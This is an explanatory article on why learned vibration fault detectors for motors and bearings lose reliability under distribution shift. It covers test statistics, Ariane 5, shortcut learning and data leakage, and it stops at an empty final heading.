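# Why a neural fault detector is reliable only in the conditions it was trained for, and how distribution shift breaks it in deployed hardware

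## What does a learned fault detector do, and what does "reliable" mean for it?

A fault detector is a model that takes sensor readings from equipment and outputs either an alarm or no alarm. Maintenance crews use fault detectors on motors, pumps and gearboxes to catch damage before it causes a breakdown, and similar detectors monitor solar inverters and computer memory. The simplest detectors use a rule written by an engineer, such as raising an alarm whenever vibration exceeds a fixed level. A learned fault detector gets its rule from recorded data. It is usually a neural network, which is a chain of arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the recorded data.

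### From vibration to alarm

*A Multimodal TinyML-Based Predictive Maintenance Architecture for Industrial IoT* (Garay, Miranda Bonomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault-detection experiment on a 250-watt bench grinder turning at 2,950 revolutions per minute. The experimenters fitted a disk with threaded holes to the grinder's shaft. A screw in one of the holes makes the disk lopsided, a fault known as unbalance, which they could add or remove at will. A sensor node on the grinder's casing holds an accelerometer and a microcontroller, a single-chip computer that runs at 64 MHz with 64 kB of working memory and 512 kB of permanent storage.

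The accelerometer passes ten readings a second to the microcontroller, and the program cuts this stream into six-second windows of 60 readings. From each window it computes ten summary numbers, called features, such as the mean, the standard deviation, the peak, and the ratio of the peak to the root-mean-square level. It rescales them with constants taken from the training data and feeds them to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower middle layer. The score is the mean squared difference between the ten input numbers and their reproduction. The node raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which Garay and colleagues set so that 95% of the healthy training windows stay below it. Running the network takes 254 microseconds.

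Ten readings a second cannot represent any vibration faster than five cycles a second. The grinder turns about 49 times a second, so the data do not contain the frequency at which the unbalanced disk shakes the casing. The detector works because the overall size and spread of the readings shifted steadily with the unbalance on this bench. Anything else that changes the size and spread of the readings can also change the score.

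### Two designs

The autoencoder is a model of healthy behaviour, which predicts what the sensors should read if nothing is wrong. The residual is the measured value minus this prediction. *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to train the model on healthy data alone to minimise the mean squared residual, then treat large residuals in use as signs of a possible fault. Training needs no examples of faults, but a large residual only shows that the readings differ from the healthy recordings, so someone still has to find out whether damage is the cause.

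The alternative is a classifier trained on labelled examples of healthy and faulty operation. The grinder project also has one, a microphone node whose network was trained on recordings of the machine balanced and unbalanced and outputs one of two labels. *Low-cost prototype for bearing failure detection using Tiny ML through vibration analysis* describes another, in which an Arduino board converts vibration into a frequency spectrum and a network labels the bearing good or faulty. If each kind of damage has its own label, a classifier can do fault diagnosis, which means naming the fault as well as reporting it.

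Many machines have no labelled fault data. Sun and Fink point out that in hydropower plants, chemical works and railways, failures are "rare by design" and wear builds up slowly, so most data sets contain few faults or none. Waiting for faults is seldom practical. Garay and colleagues cite rated lives of 10,000 to 40,000 operating hours for rolling bearings, or about one to four and a half years of continuous running. Faults can be caused on purpose, but the group could sustain one recording of severe unbalance for only 43 seconds because running longer risked structural damage. Researchers therefore rely on a few public data sets. The bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University are the most used for vibration, according to *Low-Cost IoT-Based Predictive Maintenance Using Vibration*. Production machines rarely come with comparable data.

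So the model of healthy behaviour is often the only option, but it needs healthy recordings that cover every normal way of running the machine. Sun and Fink note that new and recently refurbished machines almost never have such recordings.

### Measuring the errors

Developers divide their recordings into three sets. They use training data to set the weights, validation data to guide choices such as the size of the network and when to stop training, and test data to compute a final score. The score is informative only if the test data played no part in training or validation. For the grinder, Garay and colleagues split the healthy recording in time order into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, then added the unbalanced recordings to the test data.

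They then recorded a second session on another day, after remounting the sensor on the same grinder. They kept the weights and reset only the scaling constants and the threshold, using 44 new healthy windows. The detector caught all 175 faulty cases but raised false alarms on 61 of the 148 healthy ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Grinder, second session |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | share of healthy cases that raise an alarm | 61 of 148, or 41% |
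| Miss rate | share of faulty cases that raise none | 0 of 175, or 0% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are real faults | 175 of 236, or 74% |
| AUROC | chance that a random faulty case scores higher than a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.97 |

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.97 and a false alarm rate of 41% on the same data, because AUROC measures how well the scores rank faulty cases above healthy ones and does not depend on the threshold. Here the ranking was almost perfect, but the threshold was too low for that day's healthy cases.

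Precision has a different weakness because it depends on the share of faulty windows in the test set. Suppose one window in a thousand were faulty, which would still be a lot for a working machine. With the same false alarm rate and no misses, only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

Many papers summarize their results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of faults caught. In the first session the autoencoder reached an F1 of 0.98. The published figures work out to 204 faulty windows, all caught, and 8 false alarms among only 25 healthy windows. That is a false alarm rate of 32%, but F1 was still high because most of the test windows were faulty. Twenty-five windows are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they are treated as independent, they are compatible with anything from about one in six to one in two, which is still clearly above the 5% that the threshold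 implied. Even 5% would be a nuisance, because a machine that runs round the clock produces 14,400 six-second windows a day, and a healthy one would set off 720 alarms unless the software waited for several flagged windows in a row.

### Reliability under given conditions

In the second session, Garay and colleagues also ran the detector from the end of the first session without resetting it. It flagged 99% of the healthy windows as faulty, although the balanced grinder was as healthy as before and the weights were the same ones that had produced the 0.98. The group attributes the change mainly to the remounting, which altered the sensor's angle to gravity, and partly to the room warming up.

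Engineers have long defined reliability relative to stated conditions, and the same qualification applies to such a detector. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the ability to perform as required without failing, over a stated period and "under given conditions". According to a note in the entry, these conditions include mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. For calculations, Electropedia defines reliability as the probability of performing as required between two points in time, again under given conditions. A bearing's rated life, for example, applies to a certain load and can't be expected to hold if that load doubles.

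Software does not wear out, so a program's operating conditions are largely the inputs it receives. The software engineer John Musa described these conditions with an operational profile, a complete list of the operations a system performs and the probability of each. In his example of a telephone service, a fax call has a probability of 0.15 (Musa, 1999). If the program fails on one fax call in a hundred and on nothing else, its failure probability per operation is 0.15 × 0.01, or 0.0015. In an office where 60% of the calls are faxes, the same code has a failure probability of 0.006, four times as high.

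Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to neural networks. They write the probability that a network misclassifies its next input as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where x ranges over all possible inputs, I(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Op(x) is the operational profile, here the probability density of meeting x in use. The developer has influence over I. The machine, its operators and its surroundings determine Op. Accuracy on a test set is an estimate of λ, but only if the test inputs follow the operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this may well fail, since developers normally collect training data in balanced proportions so that the network does well on every class. The grinder's first test set had about eight faulty windows for every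 healthy one, which is nothing like the life of a real grinder.

Engineers ran into this gap well before neural detectors. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Labs study, describes a large industrial system whose testers already used an operational profile to choose their tests. Measured reliability in the beta test still differed from what they had expected, which the study attributes to a different operational profile.

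### Ariane 5

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a well-documented case of sound software used in the wrong conditions. The rocket carried two identical inertial reference systems, units that measure its attitude and movement for the flight computer. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) reports that their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One software function aligned each unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, which was left over from a feature for restarting an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share their software.

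The function computed a value that depends on horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value could not get that high on an Ariane 4 trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the conversion failed in the backup unit and, about 0.05 seconds later, in the active one. Both units shut down, as their specification required. The flight computer then processed diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up. The backup unit did not help because it ran the same software on the same trajectory.

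Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might overflow but protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that caused the failure, because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values in range. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in that analysis. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test covered it. The specification also didn't state the unit's operational restrictions. *Ariane 501* (1996), a summary by the European Space Agency (ESA), calls the tests "not sufficiently representative". The board recommended, among other things, identifying every implicit assumption in the code about the values it would receive and adding trajectory data to the test requirements.

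That advice is harder to follow for a neural network. On Ariane 5 the limit was in the code, and engineers could list the variables at risk by inspecting it. Their mistake was about the trajectory. The grinder's autoencoder has roughly a thousand weights, none of which is a limit on speed, temperature or mounting angle. It accepts any ten numbers and returns a score, with no overflow or error message when the numbers come from conditions absent from its training data. The closest it has to a declared range is its scaling constants and threshold, which summarise about 77 healthy windows, less than eight minutes of running. To find out where the detector is valid, an engineer has to establish which speeds, temperatures and mounting those minutes covered, and then which of these affect the score. A manufacturer can print a permitted range on the data sheet, but someone still has to measure whether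 the detector works throughout that range.

### The limits of small hardware

A detector on a server could store its readings and retrain on them whenever its results got worse, but most detectors like the grinder's have too little memory to do this. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on microcontrollers that learn after installation. The devices range from a processor inside the sensor package, with 8 kB of memory and a 5 to 10 MHz clock, to chips with around 500 kB. *TinyML in Industrial IoT* (Alharthi, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) also puts the typical device below 1 MB of working memory; a phone has thousands of times as much.

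A finished network fits easily into this space and runs in 254 microseconds on the grinder. Training needs much more memory because the weights, the input, the intermediate results and any stored examples must all be in working memory at the same time. Engineers therefore usually train the model on an external computer and load it onto the device, which from then on only computes scores.

Energy is also limited. In the grinder system, the node's processor draws 3.7 milliamperes while running, and the gateway's Wi-Fi radio draws up to about 370 milliamperes while transmitting. Designers save power by sending alarms and scores instead of raw readings, so an engineer has little data to check when the alarms start to seem wrong. Garay and colleagues provide for retraining in the cloud and sending new weights over the air, but each update requires fresh data, new testing and a working connection,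 so a model may stay in service unchanged for a long time.

Labels are even scarcer. Usually nobody learns the true state of a bearing until a technician opens the machine, and until then the device can't compute its own false alarm rate or miss rate. If the device learns on site, nobody can validate the model in advance either, because the version that will run doesn't exist yet at the time of testing. Pavan and colleagues count this among the defining constraints of the field.

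## Why does a test result stop holding when conditions change?

Suppose a developer runs a finished detector on 3,000 cases with confirmed faults, and it raises an alarm every time. The measured miss rate is zero, but the true miss rate may be higher, since a detector that misses one fault in 10,000 would usually pass the same test. The result still puts an upper limit on the true miss rate. Langford (2005) derives this limit in a few lines in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*.

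Let P be the distribution that the test cases come from, and p the chance that the detector misses a random faulty case from P. The detector catches one such case with probability 1 − p, and n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is never more than e^(−pn). If p is above 3/n, this probability is below e^(−3), or about 5%. So if the detector catches all n faulty cases, the developer can state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 3/n. For n = 3,000 the limit is 0.1%. The same argument applied to healthy cases gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Drug researchers use the formula too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives 3/n as the upper limit on the risk of a side effect when none of the n patients in a trial has it.

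Many people instead report the average error plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford points out that this interval has zero width when a test shows no errors, so a detector would appear perfect with the same certainty after three cases as after 3,000.

The proof multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only if the cases are independent, meaning that the result on one does not change the odds on the next. It uses the same p each time, which is valid only if every case comes from the same P. The limit applies to a working plant only if the faults there also follow P, so P must match the operational profile. Langford calls independent draws from one distribution the "only unverifiable assumption" of the theory. In his example of weather forecasting, the assumption is a reasonable approximation for days that are well separated. It is a much worse approximation for six-second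 windows recorded back to back on one motor.

### Thousands of segments from a few bearings

Vibration data sets are large mainly because researchers cut long recordings into short segments. A ten-second recording at 12,000 readings a second yields 117 segments of 1,024 readings each. All 117 come from the same bearing, with the same mounting and load and nearly the same temperature, so a detector that catches the fault in the first segment will probably catch it in the rest.

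*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) lists how many physical bearings are behind the public data sets. Its selection from the Paderborn University data has 1,360 recordings but only 17 bearings, each recorded 20 times under each of four operating conditions. Eleven of the bearings are faulty, and they account for 880 recordings. If a detector missed none of the 880 and the recordings were independent, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.34%. If all 80 recordings of a bearing give the same result, the test has only 11 independent results, and the exact limit rises to 24% (3/n is slightly too cautious for so small an n). The Case Western Reserve data are worse because they include only two healthy bearings. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on any healthy recording, it could still raise them on as many as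 78% of healthy bearings.

Real data usually lie somewhere between full independence and full repetition. For groups of roughly equal size, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the approximation

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of segments, m the number of segments per unit, ρ the correlation between segments of the same unit, and n_eff the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings come from 30 people, 20 from each. With ρ = 0.6, the 600 segments are worth about 48 independent ones. Since ρ is rarely known, Baygin and colleagues consider it safer to take the number of units as the sample size. They also warn that repeating the test with new random splits doesn't help. The scores may agree closely from one split to the next, but no new units have entered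 the data.

The unit for counting samples depends on the claim being tested. If the detector will monitor new bearings, each bearing is one sample, but if it will stay on the same machine, the unit may be the day or the mounting. The bench grinder's detector caught all 175 faulty windows in its second session, which would limit the miss rate to 1.7% if the windows were independent. But all 175 followed a single remounting of the sensor, so they count as only one sample for predicting performance after the next remounting.

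Misses can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with two numbers, the probability x that a program fails on any one demand and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of n successes in a row is then

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ = 1, it reduces to 1 − x, so n passed tests give no more evidence than one. A detector that misses 1% of faulty cases, with independent misses, has less than a one in ten trillion chance of getting through 3,000 such cases without a miss. If the overall miss rate is still 1% but the misses come in runs of 100 on average (λ = 0.99), the chance is 73%. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated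 Tests* (2022), finds that assuming independence sometimes has almost no effect on a reliability claim and sometimes has too large an effect to ignore.

Dependence affects the alarm limit as well as the test. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) studies how far the share of new cases below a cutoff strays from its target when the cutoff is set at a chosen percentile of grouped data. For large samples, the variance of that share grows by the same kind of factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, but here ρ measures how strongly members of a group tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff, so it changes with the cutoff. In a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for a cutoff at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile.

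The grinder's limit was the 95th percentile of about 77 healthy windows. If these windows were independent, the true false alarm rate would usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of 5%, according to Noonan's formula. The first session's rate was 32%, so an assumption must have failed within a single session. The windows may have depended on one another, or the readings may have drifted during the recording. The autoencoder may also have reproduced the windows it was trained on better than new ones, which would have made the limit too low.

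### Three ways for the distribution to change

More units and longer recordings can repair a lack of independence, but they are no help if the plant's distribution differs from P. To see what can differ, write X for the reading and Y for the health state. Their joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the two, splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

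P(X) describes how often each reading occurs, and P(Y | X) is the probability that the machine is faulty or healthy given the reading. P(Y) gives the shares of faulty and healthy cases, and P(X | Y) describes the readings that machines in each state produce. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track students' learning, defines the three standard kinds of shift according to which factor changes.

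| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Hardware case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | a motor moves to a new load, and the detector also reads the load |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | the fleet gets older and more machines are faulty |
| Concept drift | P(Y \| X) | often P(X), in the strict definition | a new cooling system changes the normal temperature |

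The first case could arise in a pump motor whose detector reads vibration and motor current, which indicates the load. During training, the motor ran mostly at half load. Then the plant raises its output, and the motor runs near full load. A given pair of vibration and current readings still means what it did before, but pairs that were rare are now common. The detector's overall error rate is an average over the readings it receives, so it changes if the detector is more accurate at some loads than at others.

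In the ageing fleet, a worn bearing shakes its housing just as a worn bearing always did, and there are simply more of them. The miss rate is an average over faulty cases only and the false alarm rate an average over healthy cases only, so pure prevalence shift leaves both unchanged. The 3/n limit on the miss rate also survives. The meaning of an alarm does change, because the odds that a given reading comes from a faulty machine are

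P(X | faulty) / P(X | healthy) × P(faulty) / P(healthy)

and the second ratio has gone up. P(X) changes too, since high readings become more common. An engineer who looks only at the readings may therefore find it hard to tell prevalence shift from covariate shift, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between them "subtle".

Concept drift can occur without a single unusual reading. Suppose a motor's windings normally reach 95 °C at full load and the detector raises an alarm at 110 °C. The plant then fits a stronger fan, and a healthy motor settles at 75 °C. A reading of 95 °C now suggests a blocked duct or a failing winding, but the detector raises no alarm because the reading is below its limit. With a weaker fan, healthy motors set off alarms.

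### Why real changes mix the three

The pump motor's shift was purely covariate only because its detector could measure the load with a current sensor. Without that sensor, the detector would face concept drift, because a vibration level that meant damage at half load may be normal at full load. The same change in load can therefore cause either kind of shift, depending on which sensors the detector uses. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes a similar point about tabular data, where changes in P(Y | X) are common because relevant variables are missing.

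Damage causes vibration, so a fault detector infers a cause from its effect. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) notes that in this direction a change in the inputs usually changes P(Y | X) as well. Even with the load measured, the covariate shift assumption holds only if the machine vibrates as before at each load and in each state of health, and faults stay as common at each load as they were before. The second condition may hold for a week after the load increases but probably not for a year, since a heavier load wears bearings out faster.

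Load then affects both the reading and the health state. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) analyses this situation for a variable that the model cannot observe. If the distribution of that variable changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change at once. Even if the relation between reading, health state and hidden variable is stable, the model cannot use it without observing the hidden variable.

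*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies the case where covariate shift and prevalence shift occur one after the other. The new probability of each combination of reading and health state is the old one multiplied by one factor that depends only on the reading and another that depends only on the health state. This covers more situations than either shift alone, and Tasche reports criticism that assuming only one of them is too narrow for common tasks. It still excludes many changes, such as a change in cooling that shifts healthy and faulty temperatures by different amounts at each load. But Tasche notes that without some assumption about the shift, unlabelled readings from the new conditions do not allow any meaningful prediction of the health states behind them.

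### A small offset and a fixed alarm limit

A small change in conditions can be enough to make a test result stop holding. Suppose the residuals of a healthy machine follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the alarm limit is 3. A certain fault moves the mean to 5 without changing the standard deviation. Then a harmless change, such as a warmer room or a remounted sensor, adds a constant offset to every residual.

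| Offset | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.003% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 0.135% | 2.3% |
| +1 | 2.28% | 0.135% |

An offset of +1 moves the healthy mean from three standard deviations below the limit to two. That multiplies the false alarm rate by 17, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out very quickly. At the grinder's pace of 14,400 windows a day, false alarms rise from about 19 a day to 328, which the crew will notice. An offset of −1 is more dangerous because it makes misses seven times as frequent while false alarms drop to about one every two days, so the detector seems to have improved.

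The model has the same weights and the same limit in all three rows. It also separates healthy from faulty equally well in each, with the two means five standard deviations apart and an AUROC of 0.9998. Only the limit is in the wrong place, and moving it by the size of the offset would return both error rates to their original values. The grinder's second session looked much like this.

Of the three shifts, the offset is concept drift. If healthy and faulty cases are equally common, the odds before the offset are 12 to 1 that a residual of exactly 3 comes from a faulty machine. After an offset of +1, the odds are 12 to 1 that the same residual comes from a healthy machine.

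### Rare faults and the precision of alarms

Prevalence shift can undermine a detector whose error rates have not moved at all. If a share q of all cases is faulty, D is the share of faults the detector catches and F is its false alarm rate, then

precision = qD / (qD + (1 − q)F)

Suppose a detector catches D = 99% of faulty cases and raises a false alarm on F = 1% of healthy ones. On a balanced test set of 10,000 faulty and 10,000 healthy cases, it raises 9,900 real alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 99%. If only one case in 10,000 is faulty in service, a million cases include 100 faulty ones and 999,900 healthy ones. The detector catches 99 of the faulty cases but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is just under 1%. If the fleet ages until one case in 100 is faulty, precision rises to 50%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

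Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, doesn't reveal the problem because it is 99% in all three situations. Vieira and colleagues point out that a detector which never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 1 − q, which would be 99.99% in the young fleet. They recommend AUROC because it doesn't depend on prevalence. That makes it suitable for comparing models, but it also means a maintenance crew can't tell from it how many of their alarms will be real.

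To reach a precision of 50% when one case in 10,000 is faulty, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating such a rate takes 30,000 independent healthy cases without a false alarm. That many segments are easy to record, but it is harder to obtain segments that are independent of each other.

### What can survive a shift

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems, ordinary training on data from the original conditions alone finds the best predictor for the new conditions as the data grow, and that no other method has a better error rate, up to a constant factor. This requires that the relation between input and output stay the same when conditions change, and that the model be "well-specified", meaning that some setting of its weights reproduces that relation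 exactly. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) states that the well-known learning algorithms work well only if training and test data follow the same distribution, which is too strong as a general statement.

How much data this takes depends on how well the training inputs cover the new ones. Suppose the healthy vibration of a motor rises linearly with load, and an engineer fits a line to 100 healthy recordings. If the recordings are spread evenly over loads from 20% to 100%, the standard error of the predicted vibration at full load is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the noise. If they all lie between 45% and 55%, the standard error is 1.7 times the noise. Any error in the prediction shifts every residual at that load by the same amount, so the narrow training set can easily produce a larger offset than the one in the example above, even though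 the motor has not changed.

The calculation also assumes a straight line. If vibration climbs steeply near full load because the frame resonates, a line fitted around half load will be wrong near full load, no matter how many recordings are used. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) explains more generally that learning from limited data may favour simple functions that fit well where the training inputs were common but poorly where the new inputs lie. So even when P(Y | X) is unchanged, the training data must have covered the new readings, or the model must have the right form to extend beyond the data.

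A detector trained on the full range of loads, with load as one of its inputs, may well keep its error rates when the plant changes its schedule. But the 0.1% limit from the 3,000 faulty cases is no longer guaranteed if their mix of loads differed from that of the new schedule, because the limit was proved only for P. Bounds that allow for a shift need more information about the new conditions. The true miss rate at the new load may be higher or lower than before, and the old test result is compatible with either.

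## What does the network learn besides the fault?

Whether a detector still works when conditions change depends on which properties of the readings it uses. For example, remounting the sensor disrupted the bench grinder's detector, in part because the detector uses the mean reading as a feature, and the mean varies with the sensor's angle.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when position no longer depended on shape. At least three rules fit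 the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A test set with the same layout can't show which rule the network has learned, because all three give the right answers on it.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. Many bearing data sets make this kind of shortcut even easier because each bearing has only one health state, so a network that can tell the bearings apart can label them correctly without any information about damage.

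### Why training favours shortcuts

Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the error on the training data. Using any property that correlates with the label can reduce that error, and networks tend to learn simple properties first.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a two-layer network trained on artificial data. The label depends on whether two of the inputs have the same sign, so neither is informative alone. A third input matches the label in nearly all the training cases. The network gets enough data that it would learn the two-input rule if the third input were uninformative, but it learns to rely on the third input instead. As the number of inputs grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the third input matches the label and 0% on cases where it doesn't.

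This happens because the weights on the third input grow exponentially early in training, so the network soon gets the common cases right by a wide margin. From then on, these cases hardly change the weights, and the exceptions are too rare to teach the network the real rule. The proof applies only when the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule but keeps the shortcut. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments on images of textures, networks similarly relied on a few coarse, low-frequency components even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

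Simplicity isn't the whole story, because the amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to writing the training labels down in as few bits as possible. A rule then has a total cost of

L + N · D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D the extra bits per example that the rule's errors cost. With few examples, the rule with the smallest L wins. With many, the most accurate rule wins, even if it is complicated and will not hold elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits that also carried a misleading colour and a small watermark. They calculated the number of examples at which a network should switch from one clue to another, and the calculated and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976. The more different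 watermarks a network had to memorise, the more data it took before it relied on them.

Marty and colleagues did not study bearings, but their formula suggests why training on many segments from a few bearings encourages memorisation. Suppose a rule based on damage takes 1,000 bits to describe, and encoding its errors takes another 0.1 bits per segment. With 10,000 segments, the total is 2,000 bits. A rule that memorises each bearing's signature and label makes no errors on the training data but takes, say, 50 bits per bearing. For 11 bearings that is 550 bits. Memorising takes fewer bits than the damage rule whenever there are fewer than 40 bearings. If the developer cuts the recordings into 100,000 segments instead, that threshold rises to 220 bearings.

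### Traces of the sensor

A signature can also come from the measuring equipment. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the barely visible traces that cameras and image compression leave in photographs. They recompressed a large set of training images with 22 different settings, assigned each class of object its own setting, and varied how often an image received that setting instead of a random one. The more often it did, the better the networks performed on test images with the same link between class and setting, and the worse they performed on the original test images. The networks also became better at recognising the make of the camera, although only the compression had changed. A network that learns to use one such trace seems to become more sensitive to others.

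A network trained on the bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University could also learn how the recordings were processed instead of learning the fault. In *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) used faulty recordings made at 12,000 readings a second. The healthy recordings existed only at 48,000, so they had to convert those to the lower rate. Conversion can leave traces in the highest frequencies, and a network trained on both kinds could in principle separate healthy from faulty by these traces alone. Their own networks couldn't learn to do this because Rosa and colleagues kept all recordings of the healthy pair of bearings out of training.

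Training on healthy data alone doesn't prevent shortcuts either. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a detector of manufacturing defects that compares each product photograph with stored photographs of flawless products and treats a large distance as a sign of a defect. It reached an F1 of 0.92 on five kinds of product, but an analysis of its scores showed that part of each distance came from fine detail in the background. They then replaced the program that shrinks the photographs with a better one, which smooths such detail away. The distances became smaller, and the miss rate rose from 4% to 26% on the same products. In a factory, such an update would seem harmless, and the lower scores would not set off any alarms.

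### Equal scores, different detectors

Suppose one vibration detector relies on the overall strength of the vibration and another on the rhythm of the impacts that a damaged bearing produces. Both catch every fault at half load, so they get the same score if the test data come only from half load. At full load, a healthy machine vibrates more strongly, and the detector that relies on strength raises false alarms.

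*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Which model a developer gets may depend on the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers that were trained identically except for the seed. They scored almost the same on the standard test, but the differences between them were in some cases orders of magnitude larger on blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded images. Similarly, the results of networks that look for eye disease in retinal photographs varied more with the seed on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training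 data than on the ordinary test.

If a developer retrains the detector on the same data with a new random seed, the new version may pass the old test and still behave differently at a load that the test doesn't cover. D'Amour and Heller recommend stress tests, which check a model under specific conditions that matter in use. The developer would have to repeat them for every new version.

The seed also complicates comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that two training runs of one model can differ by a statistically significant amount. In simulations based on medical imaging, showing that one model beats another required more evidence once this variation was included.

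### When the test shares bearings with the training data

Data leakage is a flaw in collecting, dividing or processing data that creates a link between inputs and labels that will not hold when the model is deployed. Vieira and colleagues, who counted the bearings behind the public data sets, also studied how leakage inflates test results. They began with an artificial example whose best possible accuracy they could calculate.

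The simulated dataset has 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples from each. A sample consists of 51 numbers. Three are fault features, which average 1.5 on faulty bearings and 0 on healthy ones. The other 48 are identity features, one for each bearing. Each averages 8 on its own bearing and 0 on all others. Every number also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

On a new bearing, only the fault features help. The best method is to average the three and raise an alarm if the result exceeds 0.75, halfway between the two groups. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the mean of each group lies 1.30 standard deviations from the limit. The share of correct decisions is therefore

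Φ(1.5 · √3 / 2) = 90.30%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No detector can beat this on new bearings.

Vieira and colleagues trained two simple models, logistic regression and a decision tree, on these data. Logistic regression multiplies each of the 51 numbers by a weight and adds the results. The tree was limited to three yes-or-no questions in a row, each about a single number. When the test samples came from the training bearings, logistic regression scored above 90.30%, which is possible only by recognising the bearings. It can store a weight for every bearing, and a value of 8 stands out from the noise. On a new bearing, those weights only add noise to the score. The tree has room for only a few bearings, so as the number of training bearings grows, it has to use the fault features. With four or more training bearings, it did better than logistic regression on new ones,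 so a developer who relied on the leaky test would have chosen the worse model.

A unit-wise split prevents this kind of leakage by putting all data from one physical component in either the training set or the test set. The two usual alternatives allow leakage. Shuffling segments at random puts pieces of the same recording in both sets. Dividing by operating condition, for example training at low load and testing at high load, separates the recordings but leaves the same bearings in both sets.

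### The same network on known and unknown bearings

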